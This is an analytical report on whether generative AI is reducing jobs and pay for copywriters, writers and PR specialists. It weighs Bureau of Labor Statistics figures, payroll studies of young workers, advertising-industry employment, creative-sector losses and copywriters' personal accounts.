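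In regular employment in Russia, by contrast, another team at the Higher School of Economics found no sign that AI was displacing whole occupations or industries (Ilyukhin, 2026, *ИИ не отнимает работу у россиян, показало исследование*). The team examined more than 700,000 vacancies posted on the recruitment site HeadHunter from 2021 to 2025, the broadcaster Vesti reported. The head of the study, Andrei Ternikov, mentioned only isolated signs in narrow niches. He gave copywriting as one of two examples, because employers there had begun to automate basic routine work.

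### Commissions that never reach a platform

Many established copywriters rarely use platforms. They find clients through referrals or work on a monthly retainer, and those clients may care more about a writer's knowledge of the business than about the price per page. If so, platform data exaggerate the losses of freelancers as a whole. But direct clients may be cutting back just as much, and there is no central record of their orders to check.

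Agencies are equally hard to observe. If an agency's clients start writing their own drafts, the agency might send less work to its freelancers, and platform data would not show their lost income.

Some work also leaves the platforms without disappearing. A client who has found a good writer online can hire the same person by email next time and avoid the platform's fee. Clients have always done this, so it distorts the trend only if it has become more common. It may have, since Liu and colleagues found more bids per job after ChatGPT's release, and a client who doesn't want to read dozens of applications has a reason to rehire a familiar writer.

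The platform data is an even weaker guide to PR jobs. The 18% rise in marketing, PR and brand strategy reflects clients' demand for outside advisers, and the category includes a lot of brand and marketing work that no press officer would do. It doesn't measure staff jobs in communications departments. A company might even hire a freelance PR adviser because it has decided not to fill a permanent post, which would raise demand on the platform while reducing demand for staff.

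## Official counts and projections for writers and public relations staff

Official statistics cover staff jobs as well as freelancers who never use a platform. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 140,300 jobs for writers and authors in 2025, up from 135,400 a year earlier, and 314,500 for PR specialists, down from 315,900.

| | Writers and authors | PR specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2024 | 135,400 | 315,900 |
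| Jobs in 2025 | 140,300 | 314,500 |
| Change | +3.6% | −0.4% |
| Projected jobs in 2035 | 139,900 | 320,200 |
| Projected growth, 2024–34 | 4% | 5% |
| Projected growth, 2025–35 | 0% | 2% |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $76,910 | $74,750 |

The number of writers therefore rose while content writing was declining on Upwork. This is possible because the official group covers many kinds of writers, including those who have lost only some of their clients. The rise is also too small to mean much, given how the Bureau calculates its totals.

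### Two surveys that count different people

The Bureau's survey of employers counted only about 48,000 writers in May 2024. It would be wrong to conclude from this count that the occupation almost tripled in a year, to 140,300 in 2025, or that AI eliminated two-thirds of the 2024 total of 135,400.

The gap consists of self-employed writers. Without them, the 2025 total would be about 49,000, close to the employer count. The Bureau has to use a separate household survey to include the self-employed. If its estimate of about 91,000 self-employed writers were wrong by 5%, the error would be about 4,600 people, nearly as large as the increase since 2024.

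Errors of that size are common in household surveys of small occupations. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the household survey's estimates for PR specialists with full-time jobs:

| Year | Full-time PR specialists | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 113,000 | |
| 2022 | 105,000 | −7% |
| 2023 | 126,000 | +20% |
| 2024 | 96,000 | −24% |
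| 2025 | 106,000 | +10% |

The number of PR jobs rose by 1% between 2022 and 2025. It grew by 20% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and fell by a quarter in 2024, so a single year's figure could be used to argue either that AI is destroying PR jobs or that it isn't, depending on the year chosen.

Most of these swings probably come from chance differences in who answered the survey. If it reaches 150 full-time PR specialists in a year, the random error is roughly 1/√150, or 8%, in each year's estimate, and about 12% in the change between two years. Changes of 10% would be common, and changes of 20% would be occasional.

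The household survey also finds only about a third as many PR specialists as the Bureau's total. A likely reason is that people describe their own jobs to the survey, so a "communications manager" may be counted under a different occupation than the one their employer would have chosen. Part-time work can't explain the gap, since most PR specialists work full time. A trend line that mixes the two sources would be meaningless.

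### Lower forecasts, with AI as one reason

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published new ten-year projections. It had expected the number of writers to grow by about 4% between 2024 and 2034, and now expects a loss of 500 jobs between 2025 and 2035, which rounds to 0%. For PR specialists, expected growth fell from 5% to 2%. The Bureau expects employment in the whole economy to grow by 3.5% (*Employment Projections*, 2026).

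The Bureau's projection for the number of writers' jobs has changed less than its projected growth rate. The old forecast of 4% growth from 135,400 jobs implied about 140,800 in 2034, and the Bureau now expects 139,900 in 2035, less than 1% lower. Most of the expected growth disappeared because the 2025 count was already within about 500 jobs of the old forecast's end point. If sampling error inflated that count, it also made the projected growth rate look lower.

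The Bureau has lowered its projections more for PR. Its earlier projection of 5% growth from 315,900 jobs implied about 331,700 in 2034, while the new projection for 2035 is 320,200, or 3.5% lower. These totals are approximate because the Bureau rounds its growth rates, but rounding can't explain a gap of more than 11,000 jobs.

The Bureau gives AI as a reason for weaker demand in both occupations. It expects the use of AI for writing to dampen demand for writers, but expects online media, advertising and reading for pleasure to keep some of them in work. For PR specialists, it mentions AI's growing role in social media but not in drafting. It also expects social media to create new PR work, and organisations to keep needing people who can respond when bad news spreads online.

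The Bureau's page on writers uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI" for artificial intelligence. This is the Trump administration's name for all AI, including ordinary chatbots, and doesn't refer to machines that surpass people. The law firm Arnold & Porter reported in November 2026 that an executive order of 29 September had directed federal agencies to use the term. The Bureau's page on PR specialists still used the usual term in late October.

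Editors and technical writers belong to the same broad group of media and communication occupations, for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects little or no change. Median pay in May 2025 was $77,920 for editors and $90,390 for technical writers.

#### How the Bureau allows for AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts its projections from historical trends and assumes that productivity and technology will keep advancing at about their past pace, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. One reason it gives for this assumption is that employers take time to work new technology into their business. Its staff then use academic research, exposure estimates and interviews with experts to look for developments that past data don't reflect, such as generative AI. They adjust an occupation's projection only when they find convincing evidence of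 a lasting change.

Most of the AI-related changes are in a few areas, including the arts and media group, which contains both writers and PR specialists. Some of these changes extend or remove adjustments made in earlier years, so not all of the difference between two editions of the projections reflects new evidence about AI.

Because of this caution, if AI changes writing jobs faster than earlier technologies changed other jobs, the Bureau will keep projecting too many writers until the losses appear in its data. The Bureau acknowledges that recent developments have raised the possibility of faster progress and that uncertainty about the effects remains very high. It also advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of a change than to exact values, so the projected loss of 500 writers is best understood as a projection that the number of writers will stay about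 the same.

Even if total employment stayed flat, employers would still hire many people. The Bureau expects about 11,900 openings a year for writers and 23,000 for PR specialists, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. Employers could most easily cut back by leaving some of these openings unfilled. If they left one in ten of the writers' openings unfilled, the occupation would lose about 1,200 jobs a year, or 8.5% of its present size over a decade, without any dismissals. This would mainly hurt people trying to enter the occupation.

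### Why writers' median pay rose

The median pay of writers with an employer rose 6.4%, from $72,270 in May 2024 to $76,910 in May 2025. Employers may have wanted writers more and paid them better, but the median can also rise when low-paid jobs disappear.

Suppose a company employs seven writers who earn $45,000, $52,000, $62,000, $72,000, $80,000, $95,000 and $130,000. Their median salary is $72,000. If the company replaces the two lowest-paid writers with AI, the median rises 11% to $80,000, even though nobody got a raise.

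We can estimate how many jobs would have to disappear for this to explain the actual increase. The lowest-paid tenth of writers earned less than $44,310 in 2025, and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $139,870. Given that spread, roughly 5.5% of writers would have earned between the old median and the new one. To raise the median that much, employers would have to cut about twice that share, or 11% of jobs (more than 5,000), all from the lower-paid half.

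The counts show no such loss. About 48,000 writers had an employer in 2024 and 49,000 in 2025, so job losses among the lowest-paid writers are unlikely to explain the whole increase in the median wage. Employers could still have replaced junior writers with a similar number of senior ones, which would raise the median and leave the total unchanged. The wage survey also pools about three years of responses, so it is poorly suited to tracking changes in a single year.

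A change in the mix of jobs can lower the median too. Among the five largest employer groups for PR specialists, government has the highest median pay, at $81,350, while the median in healthcare and social assistance is $64,550. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that federal employment outside the postal service fell by 82,000, or 3.8%, in the year to October 2026. If many federal press officers were among those who left, the median pay of PR specialists could fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

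### Jobs at advertising and PR firms

The Bureau publishes job totals by occupation once a year and by industry every month. Journalists writing about this subject usually quote the industry figure for "advertising, public relations, and related services", which covers everyone at such firms, including accountants, designers and people who sell billboard space. Only 12% of PR specialists, or about 38,000, work in this industry, and they make up about 8% of its workforce.

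Writers make up an even smaller share of advertising employment. About 12,600 writers work in professional, scientific and technical services, a much larger sector that includes advertising. Even if they all worked in advertising and a quarter of them lost their jobs, advertising employment would fall by 0.7%.

The actual decline has been about that size. EMARKETER's *Ad industry jobs fall by 6,900* (2026) reported that employment fell 1.4%, from 482,900 in August 2025 to 476,000 in August 2026. The Bureau later raised the August 2026 figure to 476,700. By October the total was 478,200, down 0.6% from a year before, while employment in the whole economy had grown 0.6%.

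Revisions to this series can be larger than the changes people are trying to explain. MultiCultClassics' *Strongest Job Growth In More Than A Year* (2025), a blog post that reproduces a report from the trade magazine Ad Age, reported 494,800 jobs in the industry in November 2025, up 2,200 from October. The October figure was therefore 492,600, but the Bureau's current figure for that month is 481,100, which is 11,500 lower.

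Such large corrections happen because the monthly figures come from a sample of employers. Once a year, the Bureau adjusts them to match a nearly complete count based on employers' tax records. The latest figure for October 2026 is 16,600 jobs lower than the original figure for November 2025, but most of that difference comes from the revision.

#### The supposed loss of 54,000 jobs

A much more alarming figure has circulated since the summer of 2025. Digiday's *How employment is projected to transform in media during the AI era* (2025) reported that the industry had 488,600 jobs in May 2025 and described this as a fall of 54,000 jobs, or 9.9%, in twelve months. The careers site Mediabistro later repeated the claim as fact.

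The claim is very probably wrong. For it to be true, the industry must have had about 542,000 jobs in May 2024 and lost an average of 4,500 a month over the next year. The reported monthly changes are much smaller. Digiday put the loss for May 2025 at 2,100, and Ad Age reported losses of 2,000 in September and 500 in October. Ad Age also called November's gain of 2,200 the biggest since April 2024. The figures published at the time also imply that the industry gained 6,200 jobs in the six months after the supposed loss, which is unlikely if it had just lost a tenth of its jobs.

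The 2024 number is probably wrong, perhaps because someone took it from a series that covers a wider group of companies. A misplaced decimal point would not explain the error, because 54,000 and 9.9% are consistent with each other.

#### Mergers and AI at the same agencies

A merger, rather than AI, could explain the smaller decline that did happen. The advertising groups Omnicom and IPG cut more than 8,000 jobs before they merged, according to EMARKETER, and the combined company expects to cut another 15,000 by mid-2028. The first round alone exceeds the 6,900 American jobs the industry lost in the year to August 2026, although both groups also have many employees abroad.

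AI can also add to the job losses from a merger, if managers who combine two copywriting teams keep fewer writers than they would have before ChatGPT. WPP, another large advertising group, is cutting hundreds of jobs while it restructures around data and AI. EMARKETER says AI's effect on advertising employment is still unclear.

### The dispute over creative-industry losses

The losses look much larger across the creative industries as a whole. The data journalist Joseph Politano used the Bureau's figures to calculate that the United States had lost more than 200,000 creative jobs in the four years since ChatGPT's release, almost 50,000 of them in the last year (Wilkins, 2026, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*). Politano compares the period to the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The technology magazine Futurism blames AI in the headline of its report on his figures,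 but a count of lost jobs doesn't show why they were lost.

Film production accounts for much of the decline. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this*, employment in the industry peaked at 289,000 in October 2022 and has recently been about 100,000 lower, partly because of several strikes since 2023. That drop could be around half of Politano's total. The peak came one month before ChatGPT's release, so any count that starts from the release starts near the top of a boom.

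Axios reports that employment in the whole information sector, which includes film, music, publishing, telecoms and data processing, has fallen by 370,000, or about 12%, since 2022. Film and sound recording make up roughly a third of the loss, which Axios links to the end of the streaming boom, mergers, and productions moving abroad. Telecoms and traditional publishing were shrinking long before ChatGPT, and many companies hired too many people after the pandemic. Axios accepts that AI has started to influence hiring and firing decisions, but considers it only part of the explanation.

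The latest year's figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics also fit poorly with the idea that AI is the main cause:

| Industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | 348,000 | 328,400 | −5.6% |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 342,800 | 327,600 | −4.4% |
| Publishing, including software | 903,500 | 880,000 | −2.6% |
| Performing arts and spectator sports | 605,000 | 592,900 | −2.0% |
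| Advertising and PR | 481,100 | 478,200 | −0.6% |
| Specialised design | 147,300 | 151,300 | +2.7% |

Advertising shrank less than sport and live performance did, and design grew, even though advertising and design firms sell text and pictures, which AI can produce cheaply. The publishing figure is hard to interpret because it includes software companies, so some of the lost jobs belonged to programmers. These totals exclude the self-employed.

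#### California's exposed occupations

*Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from Otis College of Art and Design in Los Angeles, argues that AI isn't responsible for California's loss of about 114,000 of its 848,000 creative jobs since late 2022. It found that the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI grew faster than the rest of the state's economy, on three measures of exposure. Writers, artists and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers, whose work AI can do less easily, lost them.

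This is good evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence about copywriters. Exposed occupations can grow as a group while one of them shrinks, especially if the group includes a large occupation such as software development. The "writers" category is also broad, and in California it includes many screenwriters.

Otis College also divided the losses into three parts using a method called shift-share analysis. Suppose California has 1,000 copywriters. Over some period, employment in the whole US economy grows by 4%, copywriting jobs fall by 10% nationally, and copywriting jobs in California fall by 18%:

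- The national effect is +40 jobs, the number California would have gained if copywriting had grown like the whole economy.
- The industry effect is −140, because copywriting did 14 points worse than the economy.
- The regional effect is −80, because California did 8 points worse than copywriting elsewhere.

Together these add up to the loss of 180 jobs. In the real data, the regional effect accounted for 57,000 lost jobs, half of the total. Otis College attributes the regional effect largely to California's high costs. It then checked whether California had fallen furthest behind the country in the sectors most exposed to AI, and found no meaningful relationship.

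That check can detect an effect of AI only if it is stronger in California than elsewhere. If AI removed 10% of copywriting jobs in every state, the loss would be part of the industry effect, and California would look no worse than the rest of the country. The analysis therefore cannot show how much AI contributed to the other half of the losses.

Otis College also reproduces census figures that give a reason not to rule out AI as a cause of job losses. About 46% of publishing companies used AI, as did 43% in film and sound recording and 41% in broadcasting, compared with 20% of all American businesses. These three industries also lost the largest share of their jobs in the latest year, although the strikes and the end of the streaming boom could explain the losses in film.

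For advertising, Otis College blames the shift in spending from television, radio and print to digital platforms, which favour shorter, cheaper formats and have pushed large agencies to merge. This shift would lower the pay for a typical piece of copy even if no client used AI.

#### Artists' earnings

*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, by Christos Makridis, a researcher at Arizona State University and Gallup, compares artistic occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. Music directors and composers have an exposure score of about 0.70, while actors score 0.18 and dancers 0.04. If AI were reducing artists' pay, composers' earnings should have fallen behind dancers'.

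In the Bureau's data for 2017 to 2024, earnings followed similar paths in occupations more and less exposed to AI. The estimated effect of exposure was slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero. But employment grew more slowly in some highly exposed occupations than in the others in 2023. The slower growth complicates the summary in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026) that jobs stayed and only tasks changed.

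Makridis also used the American Community Survey, a large census survey that includes freelancers. Artists in occupations exposed to AI earned modestly more in 2023 but had lost part of this gain by 2024. Their total hours rose more clearly from 2022 and stayed high. If hours rose by more than earnings, these artists were being paid less per hour, as the Bangladeshi freelancers in Hasan's interviews feared. The rise in hours could equally mean that AI helped them find more work.

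Makridis suggests that marketing and communications may follow the same pattern as the arts, in which tasks change but roles survive. But a composer usually sells work under their own name, while a copywriter's client often doesn't care who wrote the text. The data also end in 2024, and a survey of working artists leaves out anyone who has quit for another job.

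## Payrolls, job advertisements and the hiring of young workers

The number of writers or PR specialists can stay level while employers stop hiring beginners, as long as older staff keep their jobs. Checking for this requires frequent records of workers' ages and occupations, which payroll companies have.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for American firms employing more than 26 million workers in total. It follows a fixed set of these firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divides them into fifths.

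Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign that AI has caused widespread job losses. The figures are much worse for people at the start of their careers.

### The 19% gap

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

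Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, which include nursing assistants, warehouse labourers and cleaners. If hospitals hired more nursing assistants, the gap would widen even if marketing departments hired as before. The measured fall in exposed jobs also depends on how researchers treat missing job titles, which affect about 30% of the sample. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers fell by 12% when Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled in missing titles from the same worker's other records, and by 8% when they left such workers out.

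Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, much as it did in the rest.

Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Hiring and departures have both slowed at all ages since 2022. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so a rise in dismissals does not explain the gap between the two groups. A communications department, for example, might not replace a press assistant who moves to another company.

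The decline in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's distinction between automated and collaborative use of Claude. They found that young workers' employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how automated an occupation's use was. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster in occupations where such use was common.

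Base pay changed little compared with employment. Employers may be slow to change salaries, and the records leave out bonuses and commissions.

### No separate figures for writers or PR staff

None of these results is specific to writing or PR. The paper's appendix lists the 50 largest occupations in each fifth. In the most exposed fifth, PR specialists rank 45th, and market research analysts and marketing specialists, grouped together, rank tenth. Writers are not in any of the lists. Among related occupations, the paper charts employment only for marketing and sales managers, as a single group. The monthly tracker that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP has separate charts only for software developers, customer service representatives, stock clerks and home health aides.

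PR may not follow the average for exposed occupations. Employment of young workers rose in about 30% of occupations in the most exposed fifth, and PR could be one of them. The result on automated use doesn't show whether it is, because the appendix gives only a few example occupations. Marketing managers are among those with the least automated use, but a manager who asks Claude to criticise a campaign plan is in a very different position from a junior employee who would have written the campaign's emails if Claude had not.

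The sample also leaves out many people who write for a living. It contains only full-time employees and very few firms with fewer than ten staff, so it misses freelancers and most small agencies.

### Doubts about AI as the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. One difficulty with attributing it to AI is that employment of young workers in exposed occupations began to fall relative to the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT existed. By mid-2020, during the pandemic, it had grown about 13 percentage points more than in those occupations. It lost all of that relative gain by November 2022 and a further 17 points by mid-2026.

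They argue that if the market had only been recovering from an unusual boom, the decline should have stopped in late 2022. This is reasonable, but the exposed occupations lost about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. AI could have started driving the decline just as the effects of the pandemic faded, but a single cause that began in 2020 would also fit.

Adjusting for education weakens the result more than adjusting for any other factor the researchers tested. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but the gap fell to 9 points once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. In a larger sample with a shorter history, the same adjustment cut the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

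It is unclear which estimate is better. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. If graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, leaving education out attributes too much of the decline to AI. The choice matters for PR, where employers usually want a degree. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment of young people fell overall, with only small differences between jobs more and less exposed to AI.

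#### Interest rates and remote work

Rising interest rates are the best-known alternative explanation. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a note by the same three researchers, points out that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. Higher rates should therefore have hurt many of the less exposed jobs more, which would have narrowed the gap.

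The August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* tests the interest-rate explanation more directly. The 18-point difference barely changes after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. Interest rates are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. However, the sensitivity figures predate 2020, mostly reflect industries that make goods, and cover workers of all ages, so they may understate how quickly a marketing department stops hiring graduates when rates rise.

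Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and managers may prefer not to hire beginners they rarely see in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposure to AI still predicted less junior hiring after they accounted for remote work, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the link between exposure and junior hiring.

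#### Comparisons within firms and with a national survey

A stricter test compares young workers in more and less exposed jobs at the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole firm equally. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, reported an 11% relative decline for the most exposed fifth. With the same rules and improved data, the decline is now about 5% and could be due to chance. A broader sample of firms gives a statistically significant decline of 7%. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimate has stayed at about 11–12%. PR specialists are in the most exposed fifth, for which the result is less certain.

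In their February note, the researchers used this test and found that the decline within firms became significant only in 2024. They concluded that other factors had probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

The gap is much smaller in the Census Bureau's household survey, the American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and the true difference could be zero. The ADP records show a difference of 13 points over the same period.

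| Sector | Difference in the ADP records | Difference in the household survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |

PR agencies are in the first sector, where the two sources agree. Press officers at hospitals, universities and government departments work in the second, where exposed young workers did better in the household survey. Part of that disagreement comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. But if any of the disagreement is real, a graduate looking for an agency job may face a harder market than one applying to a hospital.

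### Evidence from other records

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link employees to their employers. It treats each industry in each state as a separate unit, such as advertising in New York. In the fifth of these units most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment. Employment in less exposed industries remained stable.

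The main cause was again a fall in hiring. Tucker found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because fewer young people were employed by then. Suppose an industry hires 20 people for every 100 it employs. If its workforce shrinks to 88, it can keep the same rate with only 17.6 hires, which means 12% fewer openings for beginners.

Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, but few employers can have reorganised their junior work around a chatbot within a few months. Some may have paused hiring because they expected AI to change their needs, but other causes could just as plausibly explain the first year's fall. Tucker also found some signs of earlier changes around the start of the pandemic, and estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in employment among young workers.

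Anthropic's study of unemployment found no systematic rise among the most exposed workers. It could have detected a rise of about one percentage point, which is enough to detect a white-collar recession that doubled their unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. A crisis among writers alone would be far too small to detect, because the most exposed quarter of American workers is about 40 million people. If all 140,300 writers were in that group and lost their jobs, its unemployment rate would rise by about 0.35 points.

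Anthropic also counted how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. In exposed occupations, the rate averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a barely statistically significant result. It found no such fall among older workers. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations did not rise, but unemployment figures would not include graduates who took other jobs, stayed in their existing jobs or went back to university.

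*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had started before AI became common at work. It found no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. An update in June 2026 reached much the same conclusion, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. This is good evidence against a general upheaval but very little evidence about writing, because if half of all American writers moved into other occupations, only about 0.04% of the workforce would have changed jobs.

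#### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared people and workplaces that use chatbots with similar ones that don't, whereas the studies above compare jobs that AI could affect. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could affect, including marketing professionals and journalists. They then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

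Using chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours up to December 2024, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. This was true even of daily users. No single occupation showed a significant effect, although estimates for individual occupations are probably less precise.

Work did change in other ways. Among chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI text or writing rules for its use.

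Employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire fewer young people than other workplaces, and their total employment did not differ either. If AI were replacing junior staff at the companies that adopted it, those companies' hiring of young people should have fallen further than at other companies. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline.

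Comparing workplaces that adopted AI with those that didn't would miss some of the work writers lose, and could even make adoption look harmless. If a shop starts using ChatGPT and cancels its contract with a marketing agency, the agency loses the work whether or not it uses AI itself. The Danish pay records also cover only employees, so they don't show what happened to freelancers.

### How the results fit together

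Total employment can stay stable while employment among beginners falls sharply, because beginners are a small share of workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes less than 0.5% of all jobs, which normal growth among older workers easily offsets.

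| Study | Main result | Losses it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 19% gap among young workers in exposed occupations | Freelancers and most small agencies |
| Tucker | 12% fall in young employment in exposed industries | Differences between occupations in the same industry |
| Anthropic | No systematic rise in unemployment | People who take other work or never enter the field |
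| Yale Budget Lab | No link between exposure and employment | Changes within small occupations or age groups |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | No effect of chatbot use on earnings, hours or hiring | Work that clients take away from other firms |

The dates also differ. The Danish records end in December 2024, the year the American decline within firms first became significant. Danish data for 2025 and 2026 could still show that adopters had begun to hire fewer juniors.

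The studies disagree about causes, however. The American studies find that exposure to AI predicts less hiring of young people, while the Danish study finds that actual use does not. Together they make it likely that young graduates have had a harder time getting into exposed office jobs since 2022. It is less certain that AI is the main reason, especially before 2024. For PR and staff writing jobs, even the first conclusion is an extrapolation from broader groups. The household survey behind the government's monthly employment figures is too small to test it directly. Each month the survey reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and software development is a much larger occupation than writing.

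### Job advertisements

Researchers can search job advertisements for titles such as "copywriter", which gives them an advantage over payrolls. Bloomberry, a company that sells business data, reported the figure most directly relevant to writers, a 28% fall in postings for them in 2025. The figure depends on which websites the company collects advertisements from, how it removes duplicates and which titles it treats as writing. It also needs a comparison with postings for other work, which may have fallen too.

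Even if postings did fall by 28%, the number of writing jobs may have fallen by less, or not at all. Suppose an employer has 100 writers, 25 leave each year, and it advertises every vacancy. If only 18 leave the next year, it places 28% fewer advertisements and still has 100 writers. Something like this may be happening, since the ADP records show that fewer people of all ages have been leaving their jobs. Beginners in this example would still have seven fewer jobs to apply for.

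Adobe, which sells creative software, has reported that job postings for creative work are rising. Its definition of creative work differs from Bloomberry's category of writers, so both reports could be accurate. More advertisements for designers or video editors would not help a copywriter who can't do either job. Adobe also benefits if companies believe that AI tools create demand for creative staff.

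AI may have made job advertisements in general a worse guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Wiles and Horton in which generative AI led employers to post more jobs but made them less likely to fill each one. If a manager can write an advertisement in two minutes, placing one no longer requires a strong commitment to hire. Postings for communications staff could therefore hold steady while hiring falls. The Russian vacancy study has the same limitation.

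### How beginners would learn the trade

Payroll data suggest a possible reason employers might want fewer junior staff, though they do not show what those staff learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can get from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they get through practice and from colleagues. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

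Their classification treats grammar and the rules of composition as codified knowledge, and persuasion, negotiation and judging the quality of work as tacit knowledge. A graduate can therefore arrive at a PR agency with mostly the skills that AI already has. The evidence for this explanation is weak, however, because a language model scored the jobs and the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education.

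Junior writers have traditionally been paid to do routine drafting while they learned the rest of the job. A press assistant, for example, learns from the director's edits to her releases and from the questions reporters ask afterward. Suppose she costs $55,000 a year, plus $10,000 of her senior colleagues' time. Her drafts are worth $50,000 and her other work $15,000, so the employer breaks even. If AI can produce the same drafts for $20,000, hers are worth only that much to the employer, who loses $30,000 a year by keeping her in the same role.

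The employer could treat that loss as an investment in a future press officer. But she may leave for a competitor once trained, so each employer has a reason to let others do the training. She could also accept lower pay, or use the hours AI saves to do $30,000 of other work, such as talking to reporters, which would teach her the harder parts of the job sooner than her predecessors learned them.

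People who edit AI drafts instead of writing their own are unlikely to learn much if they spend only a few minutes on superficial changes, as the participants in Noy and Zhang's experiment did. A beginner needs somebody to explain why a fluent sentence is wrong for a particular client. A chatbot can give some of this feedback at any hour, but it may have little information about the client or the reporters who cover it.

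AI could also help outsiders enter the field. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation, and that the earnings of those who did grew faster. Most moved into IT support and office work, which don't require formal qualifications. Someone who knows an industry well but writes poorly could plausibly move into copywriting in a similar way. Low-paid content jobs on freelance platforms, another traditional way for beginners to start, have become scarcer.

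A shortage of experienced writers would take years to appear. If an agency hires ten juniors a year and three stay for a decade, each intake eventually yields three senior staff. If it hires only seven, it gets about two, but it won't notice the difference until the mid-2030s. Higher pay for experienced staff might then persuade employers to train beginners again, but people who couldn't get a first job in the 2020s may have settled into other careers.

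## What writers, communications staff and employers report

Payroll records can show that a company is hiring fewer junior writers, but not why. Writers and employers often give reasons, but these are not always reliable. A writer may have to guess why a client stopped sending work, and an employer may choose the explanation that investors will like best.

### Copywriters' accounts

In 2025 the technology journalist Brian Merchant collected stories for the series *AI Killed My Job*, and the December instalment was about copywriters. Willison (2025), in *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, says that it contained accounts from 12 professionals and that AI writing tools had devastated all their careers.

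One of the 12 had expected a full career in copywriting and had been able to give other people work. This writer ended up editing AI drafts at a steep discount, on the grounds that "most of the work is already done". The writer described a lasting loss of self-worth.

Such a discount can cost a writer more than it seems to. Suppose a writer used to charge $500 for a piece that took ten hours, or $50 an hour, and the client now offers $200 to fix an AI draft. If the job takes three hours, the writer earns $67 an hour but needs more clients to fill the week. If the draft is full of errors and takes seven hours, the rate falls to $29. Clients may not be able to tell which kind of draft they have sent, because one with invented facts can read as smoothly as a sound one.

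*Copywriters who lost work to AI tell their stories* (disassociated, 2025) quotes another person, who had written and edited corporate content for about a decade. In spring 2023, the small marketing start-up where this person had worked for six months laid off most of its staff. AI may have been the reason, but ChatGPT had been available for only about half a year, and higher interest rates had made it harder for start-ups to raise money.

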